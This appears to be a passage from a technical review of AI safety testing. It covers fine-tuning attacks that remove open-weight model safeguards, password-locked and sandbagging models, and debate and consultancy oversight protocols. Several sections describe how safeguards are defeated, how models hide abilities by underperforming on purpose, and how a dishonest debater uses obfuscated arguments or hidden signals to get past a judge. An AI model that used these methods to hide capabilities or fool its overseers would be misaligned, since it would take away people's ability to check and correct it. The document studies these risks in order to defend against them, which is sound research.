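The evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, six of them urgent. It later judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the urgent ones and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology but did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to them.

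METR also notes that its review did not cover better-resourced actors. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the new weights, which a malicious user could then build on without paying for the training. Leaving such actors out of the adversary set seems a serious omission, because the attacker's own budget no longer limits how much training the model has had.

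It is hard to know whether anyone has since made gpt-oss more dangerous than OpenAI did, because an attacker who succeeded would have little reason to publish. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release. It also lists other changes that tests should cover, such as compressing a model or merging it with another.

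### Safeguards under stronger fine-tuning

A model's dangerous abilities would matter less if fine-tuning could not remove its safeguards. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences to prevent this. The inventors of a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (updates of the model's weights), but even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) takes this comparison from Casper and colleagues.

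Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, most of them small, and tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 by how usefully a model complied with harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the version of a model that scores as most harmful may be too damaged to help anyone. For example, Qwen3-8B's score on that test fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers maximised harmfulness alone.

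For every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. Five of the models had built-in defences. One of these defences, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's general test score from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

The same study shows how a weak attack can make a defence look good. In one experiment, the attacker could take at most 64 steps and only 2% of the training data was harmful. A carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82.

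An attacker may need only more training steps, not a better method. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued the same attack for 3,375 steps. They tested six defences on four models at three learning rates, and all 72 runs left the model more harmful than it started. The average increase was 0.37 on a similar scale, though the smallest was 0.02. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B ended between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended version ended at 0.528.

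Zloczower and colleagues attribute this to each defence assuming a limited attacker. Some defences, for example, train the model to withstand a simulated attack of a few steps. A real attacker can see the released weights and take more steps, so the attacker again benefits from moving second.

One defence, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr-7B, whose harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But even before the attack, the model scored much lower on general tasks with VAA, 0.43 instead of 0.66. A longer attack might still have worked.

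Some attackers don't need to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simpler methods also get past defences designed to withstand fine-tuning. These defences suppress harmful answers but leave the underlying knowledge in the model.

### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

A developer can instead try to prevent the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not make the models noticeably worse at unrelated tasks.

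The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with defences added after training. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The same fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

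Ten thousand steps is a long attack by the standards of this research, but it took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the compute available to the attacker in OpenAI's study. O'Brien and colleagues used test questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and their models were small. Larger models might relearn the material from fewer examples.

An attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

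Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge of a whole technical field, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They also count gpt-oss as a case where filtering failed. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability without that reduction. This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because a model can learn a lot from the remaining half.

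### Password-locked models

When training fails to bring out a dangerous ability, either the model lacks it or the training was inadequate. To measure how often a method misses hidden abilities, testers need models that they know have them.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to perform a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then trained this locked model without using the password and compared its new score with the score it reaches when given the password.

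For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. If the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model's score stayed below its full level however many examples it saw. This makes it harder to test models that are better at a task than anyone who could write the examples.

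Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise correct answers but no examples of them. It recovered most of the hidden coding ability but did worse on maths, where the locked model was imitating such a poor performer that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues caution that a password is a simple switch, and that an ability hidden for other reasons might be harder to recover. In a small artificial experiment, models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as models that learned to hide it later.

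In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with locked models of 70 billion parameters, as part of an exercise in catching models that underperform on purpose. Training on one correct example from the relevant test recovered the full hidden ability. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help and lowered most scores. One model hid its ability on only a single hacking test, and training it on other tasks had almost no effect on its score on that test. A tester therefore has to train on the right task, which is difficult without already suspecting which ability is hidden.

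More recent work tries to recover hidden abilities without retraining. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activations and tests it on five kinds of deliberately underperforming model. For password-locked models, the method uses activations recorded with the password present, which a real tester would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out this limitation, since anyone who knows the password can just use it, and presents a method that works without the password.

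### Revealing an ability or adding one

Training can miss a hidden ability if it is too weak, but strong training can teach the model a new one. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on one example raised a locked model's score on the hacking test by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. A model that was hiding nothing gained 10 points on a set of science questions. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the example.

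Retraining can teach a model a new ability, and whether it is a mistake to count that ability depends on the tester's question. If the tester wants to know whether the model was hiding something, a newly learned ability is a false alarm. One safeguard is to give the same training to a similar model known to be honest and see how much it improves.

An attacker can also teach an open-weight model new abilities, so the worst case should include any that fit within the attacker's budget. These must be real abilities, because memorising the answers to a test doesn't make a model more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues guarded against memorisation by keeping the professional-level hacking puzzles out of the training data and using them only for the final test.

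Testers also need to know whether they stopped too early. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and general ability repeatedly as the attack continues. If harmfulness is still rising at the last measurement and the model remains capable, the result probably underestimates how harmful the model could become.

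## Debate as a built-in adversary

The tests described so far used an adversary outside the system being tested. An oversight protocol such as debate also has a built-in adversary, a critic that attacks each answer to help the judge.

In the earlier notation, this inside critic is part of the protocol P and is meant to lower the worst-case failure rate W(P). An outside tester chooses the strategy a and tries to measure W(P) without changing P, for instance by playing a participant who defends a false answer. If the judge accepts that answer despite the critic, the tester has found a failure of P.

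Debate is the best-known protocol with a built-in critic. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Neither debater has to lie, since each chooses which answer to defend and both may choose the same one. To test the protocol, however, the researchers made one debater lie. Two programs argued about which digit an image showed and took turns revealing a total of six pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. For each image, the researchers tried all nine possible lies and counted a failure if any of them won. The judge was still right on 88.9% of images, compared with 59.4% when it saw six pixels chosen at random.

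### The rules of the game

A debate in the original proposal runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, and training rewards them accordingly.

For example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Someone judging alone might have picked Bali because it sounds warmer, without thinking about the passport, or ruled it out without knowing about the faster service. The exchange ends when one debater can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

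The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to support a false answer with further statements, at least one of which must also be false. The honest debater only has to expose one false statement. The liar must then defend that statement with smaller ones, until the dispute is about something simple enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

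A developer would need full debates only during training. Afterwards, the developer could take a debater's opening answer, assuming the debater has learned to give answers it can defend. The critic would then be absent when the system is in use, so its effect would depend entirely on how well the training had worked.

### How a short debate can settle a huge question

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes up to a million, when there are actually 78,498. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add about 20 pairs of figures and check whether one number is prime. If Alice had told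 the truth, Bob could never have found a wrong half.

The same idea works for many other problems. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes one reply, Alice can win if she has a statement that stands up to every possible reply. In a longer debate, she also needs a good answer to each reply Bob might make. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect play in debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. A judge who only checks a proposed solution can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

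The judge needs to read only part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that for any problem debate can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling that length adds a constant number of bits.

Both results describe what debate can do in principle. The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always applies the rules correctly. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half is wrong. That is easy for numbers up to a million, but for numbers with hundreds of digits the best known methods would take far too long. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies and do not expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

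### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited computing power mattered a great deal. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges. Some debaters had to defend wrong answers, so these experiments tested the protocol from outside. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate.

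Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so some smaller numbers must divide it, but nobody knows which. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She argues that no number below some value X divides it, and that no number above X does either (apart from the number itself). Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false. But to reliably pick a false one at this and every later split, he would have to find a factor, which no known computer can do, so he can only guess. After about 1,000 splits, the debate will almost certainly have reached a number that is not a factor. The judge confirms that this number does not divide RSA-2048 and gives Alice the win.

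Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so questioning her will not reveal it.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because Bob could explain to the judge that factors are very hard to find, so his failure to find one proves little. But they could build obfuscated arguments that looked much like honest ones for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about a ball on a string. To build one, the liar repeatedly picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the liar has probably assumed several plausible falsehoods, without needing to know which subclaims they are, and can easily use them to defend the wrong answer.

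The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments, because honest arguments are often long too. Suppose two arguments each have 1,000 steps, and the first is entirely correct while the second contains one error. In both cases, one debater says there must be a mistake but can't say where. Checking one step at random finds the error in the second argument 0.1% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 950 different steps, nearly the whole argument.

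Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA, which are roughly those with a written argument that the debaters could check from start to finish. This would exclude a lot of expertise. Experts can rightly be 90% confident of many answers from experience without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

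### Writing out the whole argument

The first reply to this problem, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), accepts the limit. In its protocol, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her reasoning in a form a person could check. The other debater, Bob, reads all of it and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. To stop Alice from changing her story, Bob and the judge can question separate copies of her that cannot communicate.

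Obfuscation no longer works because Bob can check every step himself. Finding an error among a million steps takes him a million checks, about as much work as Alice did to write them. An honest debater can win with this amount of work even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The human judge's work does not grow with the length of the argument. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In the simplest version, a true claim always wins and a false one always loses if the honest side follows the protocol.

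Human judgments vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which Alice predicts how raters will judge. Their example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice loses if the share who find a clear flaw is too far from 75%. The proof requires that small changes in such shares cannot add up to a large change in the final conclusion.

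The published protocol needs a constant number of ratings per dispute, but its formula puts that number at roughly 20 million ratings of the one disputed step, even if the final conclusion never shifts by more than the individual ratings do. A practical version would presumably use far fewer and give up the formal guarantee.

A more basic drawback is that Alice must write the full argument. For a large piece of software, she would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. In the original game, the debaters only had to examine the part in dispute.

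### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims but changes the critic's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims, and never has to name a flaw. Alice then picks one subclaim for the debate to continue on and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

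Alice earns points by catching Bob in an inconsistency. Each round's score depends on the difference between the probability Bob gave for a claim and the probability implied by his new probabilities for its subclaims. Alice gains points in proportion to this difference if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she named it incorrectly. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities.

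Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims that must all be true for it to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the original rules, Bob would have to pick one, and would probably pick a true one and lose. Now he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true, but Alice's main claim no chance. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw among ten subclaims again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. She therefore has little to gain from an argument whose flaw she cannot find.

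However, Bob can also use doubt against honest arguments. If a true conclusion needs many subclaims to be exactly right, he can slightly lower the probability of each and make the conclusion look false. The honest side therefore needs a "stable" argument. Suppose each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are combined. With ρ = 4, a 1% chance of error in each subclaim can cause at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion.

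Stability matters only for completeness, the requirement that an honest debater can win with a true claim. Soundness holds without stability, so a dishonest debater gains nothing from an unstable argument. If the only available argument for a claim is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true.

An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in its main theorem. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

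The theorem is also weaker than it may seem. It states that for any Alice there is a Bob who can hold her off with a limited amount of extra computation. But the limit contains a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the two debaters' computation is comparable only when each split is small. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody can run, because every step uses the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training still has to find one.

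### Checking one subclaim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the subclaims. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues on that. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim.

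Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if a majority of the 99 papers on a subject support it, so it needs at least 50. Alice says that 66 papers do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 do not. Bob then has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of catching a lie by checking one of the 66 at random. He doesn't need to know which papers Alice has misrepresented.

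The general rule uses fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues show to be equivalent to stability. Each subclaim is given a weight of zero or more, so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight, over all the subclaims, that meets this condition. In the example, 17 mistakes among the 66 papers overturn the conclusion, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, or just under 4.

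Bob also uses these weights to choose a subclaim, picking each one with a probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her mistakes have a total weight of at least 1, so his chance of picking one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

If Bob picks a false subclaim, Alice has to defend it in the next round, and any set of supporting subclaims she offers must again contain a mistake. Suppose the rules limit the sensitivity to 4 and the debate has three levels of splitting. One run then catches Alice with a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. Each run needs only one human judgment, so many runs are practical. The chance that a false claim survives n runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 190 runs. By comparison, if every split had 99 subclaims, checking everything at the bottom level would take 99³, or 970,299, judgments.

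Now suppose Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. A single mistake would overturn the majority, so a random check might catch her only one time in 50, and the sensitivity is 50. With three such levels, the chance of catching her could be as low as 1 in 125,000 per run, and a 95% chance would take about 374,000 runs. If the sensitivity limit is 4, Bob objects and Alice loses immediately. This happens even if the 50 papers do support the claim, unless she can find an argument for it within the limit.

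Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, since a conclusion is suspect if a single uncertain human judgment could change it. The restriction seems right for evidence from many studies, but it excludes mathematical proofs, in which every step usually has to be correct. A proof with 99 necessary steps has a sensitivity of 99. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give such steps to a proof-checking program and debate only the fuzzier claims.

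### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over questions drawn from some distribution. If training succeeds, Alice will answer nearly all of them correctly, perhaps 99%. But she could be wrong on the same 1% every time, and someone who chooses the questions could ask only those.

Li and colleagues' protocol has a worst-case guarantee, provided that Bob follows the instructions and the human judgments are right. In the example above, a false answer to any question has at least a 1/64 chance of losing each run, whatever Alice does.

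The two protocols also differ in which player must adapt to the other. Prover-estimator debate relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds. A suitable Bob exists for every Alice, but he may have to change when Alice does. This is a problem for a developer who trains Bob and then deploys him, because an outside adversary can train a new Alice against the finished Bob, as researchers trained new adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo. The theorem does not guarantee that this Bob will be suitable for the new Alice.

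In the sensitivity-based protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it does best whatever the opponent does. Bob follows the same instructions against every Alice. Even if Alice knows these instructions in full, she cannot predict which subclaim he will draw at random, so an adaptive attack gives her no advantage. Li and colleagues also expect training to be more stable when each debater has a dominant strategy, but their paper contains no experiments.

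### Why better rules alone may not help

Li and colleagues proved that their protocol is close to the best possible if human judgment is treated as a black box, meaning that the protocol can obtain judgments but cannot examine how people reach them. If an argument has d levels and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε on both true and false claims needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgments. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and 95% reliability, the minimum is 58 judgments, about a third of the protocol's 190. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the argument are different.

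This count includes Bob's own predictions of what a human would say. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same argument with a single human judgment, but it would take more computation because Bob would first have to go through all 970,299 subclaims. Because of the lower bound, no protocol can make the total of human effort and computation small for a highly sensitive argument.

Dropping the assumption that human judgment is a black box would help in theory. In classical interactive proofs, one untrusted prover can prove anything in PSPACE to a verifier, because the verifier can work with the exact definition of the computation. For human judgment, this would mean something like reading the code that produces it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether partly relaxing the assumption could work.

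Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. They show that a judge can instead spot-check a single prover if the conclusion is robust. Suppose a conclusion can be false only if more than 5% of the human judgments reported in its support are wrong. If it is false, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The difficult part is stopping the prover from changing its record after the judge has chosen which entries to check. Chen and colleagues therefore have the prover commit at the start to a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole record.

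Like Li and colleagues' protocol, spot-checking may require the judge to check every judgment if the conclusion depends on all of them. Earlier researchers had proved that no single-prover method can avoid this for every computation. The two approaches suit different tasks, though, because Chen and colleagues' method needs a full specification of the computation at the start, whereas Li and colleagues' protocol lets Alice build her argument as the debate proceeds.

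### Mistaken judges and hidden aims

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that all these theorems treat the human judgments as correct by definition. They study a person who questions a single model and sometimes makes mistakes while checking its answers. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted, but it also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected by mistake.

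This matters for a protocol that needs many runs. Suppose the judge wrongly rules against an honest Alice in 1% of runs. If a single loss rejects a claim, a true claim will survive 190 runs only about 15% of the time. The judge could allow a few losses, but would then need more runs to tell true claims from false ones. Predictable mistakes are worse than random ones, because a dishonest Alice can steer the debate towards questions that the judge gets wrong. Irving and colleagues worried that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Experiments are needed to measure how often real judges make such mistakes.

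A debate can also go wrong even when the verdict is right. A debater can usually choose among many true statements, and the rules don't determine which it picks. For example, a model could correctly defend the claim that a drug works while choosing the evidence that most favours one manufacturer. A red team that counted only wrong verdicts would not record this as a failure. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debater's freedom to pursue a hidden aim without losing the debate.

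Holland and colleagues analysed one case mathematically, using the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice predicts human judgments. The judge has to tolerate small errors in her predictions, so Alice can pass on information about a fact unrelated to the question by shifting each prediction slightly depending on that fact. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while her chance of winning stays almost the same.

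As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the critic also look for errors that consistently lean in the same direction over many rounds. This reduces Alice's ability to send hidden signals but gives the judge more work. It limits only this kind of signal, and Alice could still choose which true statements to make and how to frame them.

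## Testing judges with a debater assigned the wrong answer

To find out how often real judges make mistakes, researchers start with questions whose answers they already know. They assign a debater to argue for a false answer, don't tell the judge which answer is true, and measure how often the judge accepts the false one. This false acceptance rate estimates how unsound the protocol is against that debater.

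The test questions stand in for harder ones whose answers nobody knows, so the researchers have to put the judge at a disadvantage. They can withhold a text that the debaters have read, or choose a judge less capable than the debaters. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt proposed using purpose-built adversaries to evaluate oversight more generally.

The simplest protocol to test this way is consultancy, in which one AI system or person argues for an answer without an opponent, and the judge can ask questions. Researchers usually assign the consultant the true answer half the time and a false answer the other half.

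### Why average accuracy hides the worst case

A judge who believes every consultant and a judge who believes none are both right 50% of the time, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Disbelieving an honest consultant is a failure of completeness, and believing a dishonest one is a failure of soundness.

Overall accuracy hid a similar difference in a real experiment. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked human judges questions about science fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The consultants had the full story and could show the judge short verified quotes from it. Some consultants were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, and others were GPT-4.

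| Consultant | Judge right overall | Judge right when the consultant was honest | Judge right when the consultant lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 74% | 87% |

The 88% follows from the other two figures if half the human consultants lied. The overall figures differ by only 6 percentage points, but people who lied fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4 when it lied. Judges did better when GPT-4 lied than when it told the truth, perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to recognise.

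In a debate between a true and a false answer, one debater always defends the false one, so the judge's error rate is also that debater's success rate. This rate is an average over questions and judges. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, the two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged. An adversary who could choose the judge or the question would therefore probably succeed more often than the average.

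A judge may also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, coding and other fields, with experts' notes on the errors in most of the flawed ones. Some of its test cases are arguments that correctly call a program faulty but blame the wrong part. A judge who rejects a program for such a reason might accept the next faulty program, and the false acceptance rate does not reflect this risk.

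### The agent score difference

A developer who uses the judge's verdicts to train a model also needs to know whether telling the truth earns a higher reward than lying. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure this by running a protocol twice on each question, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for a false one. Let p<sub>true</sub> be the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p<sub>false</sub> the probability it gives the false answer in the second. The agent score difference is

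ASD = ln p<sub>true</sub> − ln p<sub>false</sub>

If the judge believes the honest AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A positive value means that honesty is rewarded more than lying. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. In this example, the judge tends to believe the AI whether it is honest or lying.

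Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show why accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the AI chooses which answer to defend and the judge always believes it. In a quick test on school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so this judge would be right equally often while providing no oversight. The agent score difference is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, because the AI would get the same score for defending a wrong answer.

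The measure depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it doesn't replace the false acceptance rate. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 give the same score as 0.8 and 0.6, although the judge finds the lie half as believable in the first case. The ratio matters for training, but a developer who relies on the judge to stop a bad output needs p<sub>false</sub> itself to be low.

In a small trial, GPT-4o-mini judged stronger models on 100 school maths problems. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors to avoid infinite values. Their formula then simplifies to 2(p<sub>true</sub> − p<sub>false</sub>), with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the format. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so consultants were rewarded almost as much for lying as for telling the truth.

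A judge who heard no arguments scored 1.24, and one who read a single argument without asking questions scored 1.23. Consultancy was therefore much worse than no help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, though this may be specific to GPT-4o-mini.

These scores are also averages, so a good score could easily hide a bad result on one question. For example, if the judge believes the truth with probability 0.5 and the lie with probability 0.9, the logarithmic score for that question is −0.59. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at a protocol's worst scores but leave this to future work.

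### The first experiments with debate

Michael and colleagues also ran debates about the same kind of story, with a second expert defending the other answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, with GPT-4-Turbo as the debaters and both people and models as judges. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

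| Who argued | Who judged | Consultancy | Debate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 74% | 84% | Michael and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% | Michael and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% | Khan and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 54% | 76% | Khan and colleagues |

Debate did clearly better in three of the four comparisons. Without any help, the people in Khan and colleagues' study were right 60% of the time and the models were right 48% of the time.

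The mistakes had different causes in the two protocols. In 46% of the mistakes in human debate, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the mistakes in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a lying consultant. Michael and colleagues therefore expect judges to do better in debate, and worse in consultancy, as the debaters and consultants become more skilled.

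Khan and colleagues tested this by making the models more persuasive. In one method, a model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument and another model picked the most convincing. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were, because lying consultants gained more from the added persuasiveness than honest ones.

This is a good sign for debate, but the honest debater improved along with the liar, and a worst-case test of a fixed protocol would strengthen only the liar. Khan and colleagues held a tournament between unequal debaters, but they used it to rate persuasiveness and measured the judge's accuracy in debates between copies of the same model.

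The results also depended on a tool that checked quotes against the story. Without it, the judges were less accurate, since a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story that supported the wrong answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including maths, logic and questions about images, with models as the judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But it was clearly better than having the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks it helped a little or not at all.

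### Whether forced lying is a fair test

Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues write that beating this baseline only shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing a single side that is wrong half the time. In actual use, a model would usually argue for its own best answer.

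In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) proposed letting the AI choose its answer, as long as training makes its answers and arguments as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues tried a version without the training. The judge was equally convinced whether the AI had chosen the right answer or a wrong one. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

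The objection applies to average accuracy but not to the false acceptance rate. If a model argues for the right answer 90% of the time in ordinary use, a test in which it lies half the time is a poor guide to how often the judge will be right. But to measure how often the judge accepts a lie, researchers have to make the consultant lie, however rarely it would choose to.

### Critics that may agree

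*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without forcing any model to lie. A model wrote its own solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether it was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. In both versions, the judge could see the whole problem and the solution.

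Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested: Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, and Qwen3.5-122B with Qwen3.5-35B. In these pairs, adding the critic reduced false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge wrongly rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Debate made no measurable difference with gpt-oss-120B and its smaller version, or with Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B.

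Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated these groups. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution. The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In a review of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one.

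Neither condition held in the two pairs that didn't benefit, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, which could partly explain why they did. Still, a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a critic, and could save money by using only the critic's first message, since further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

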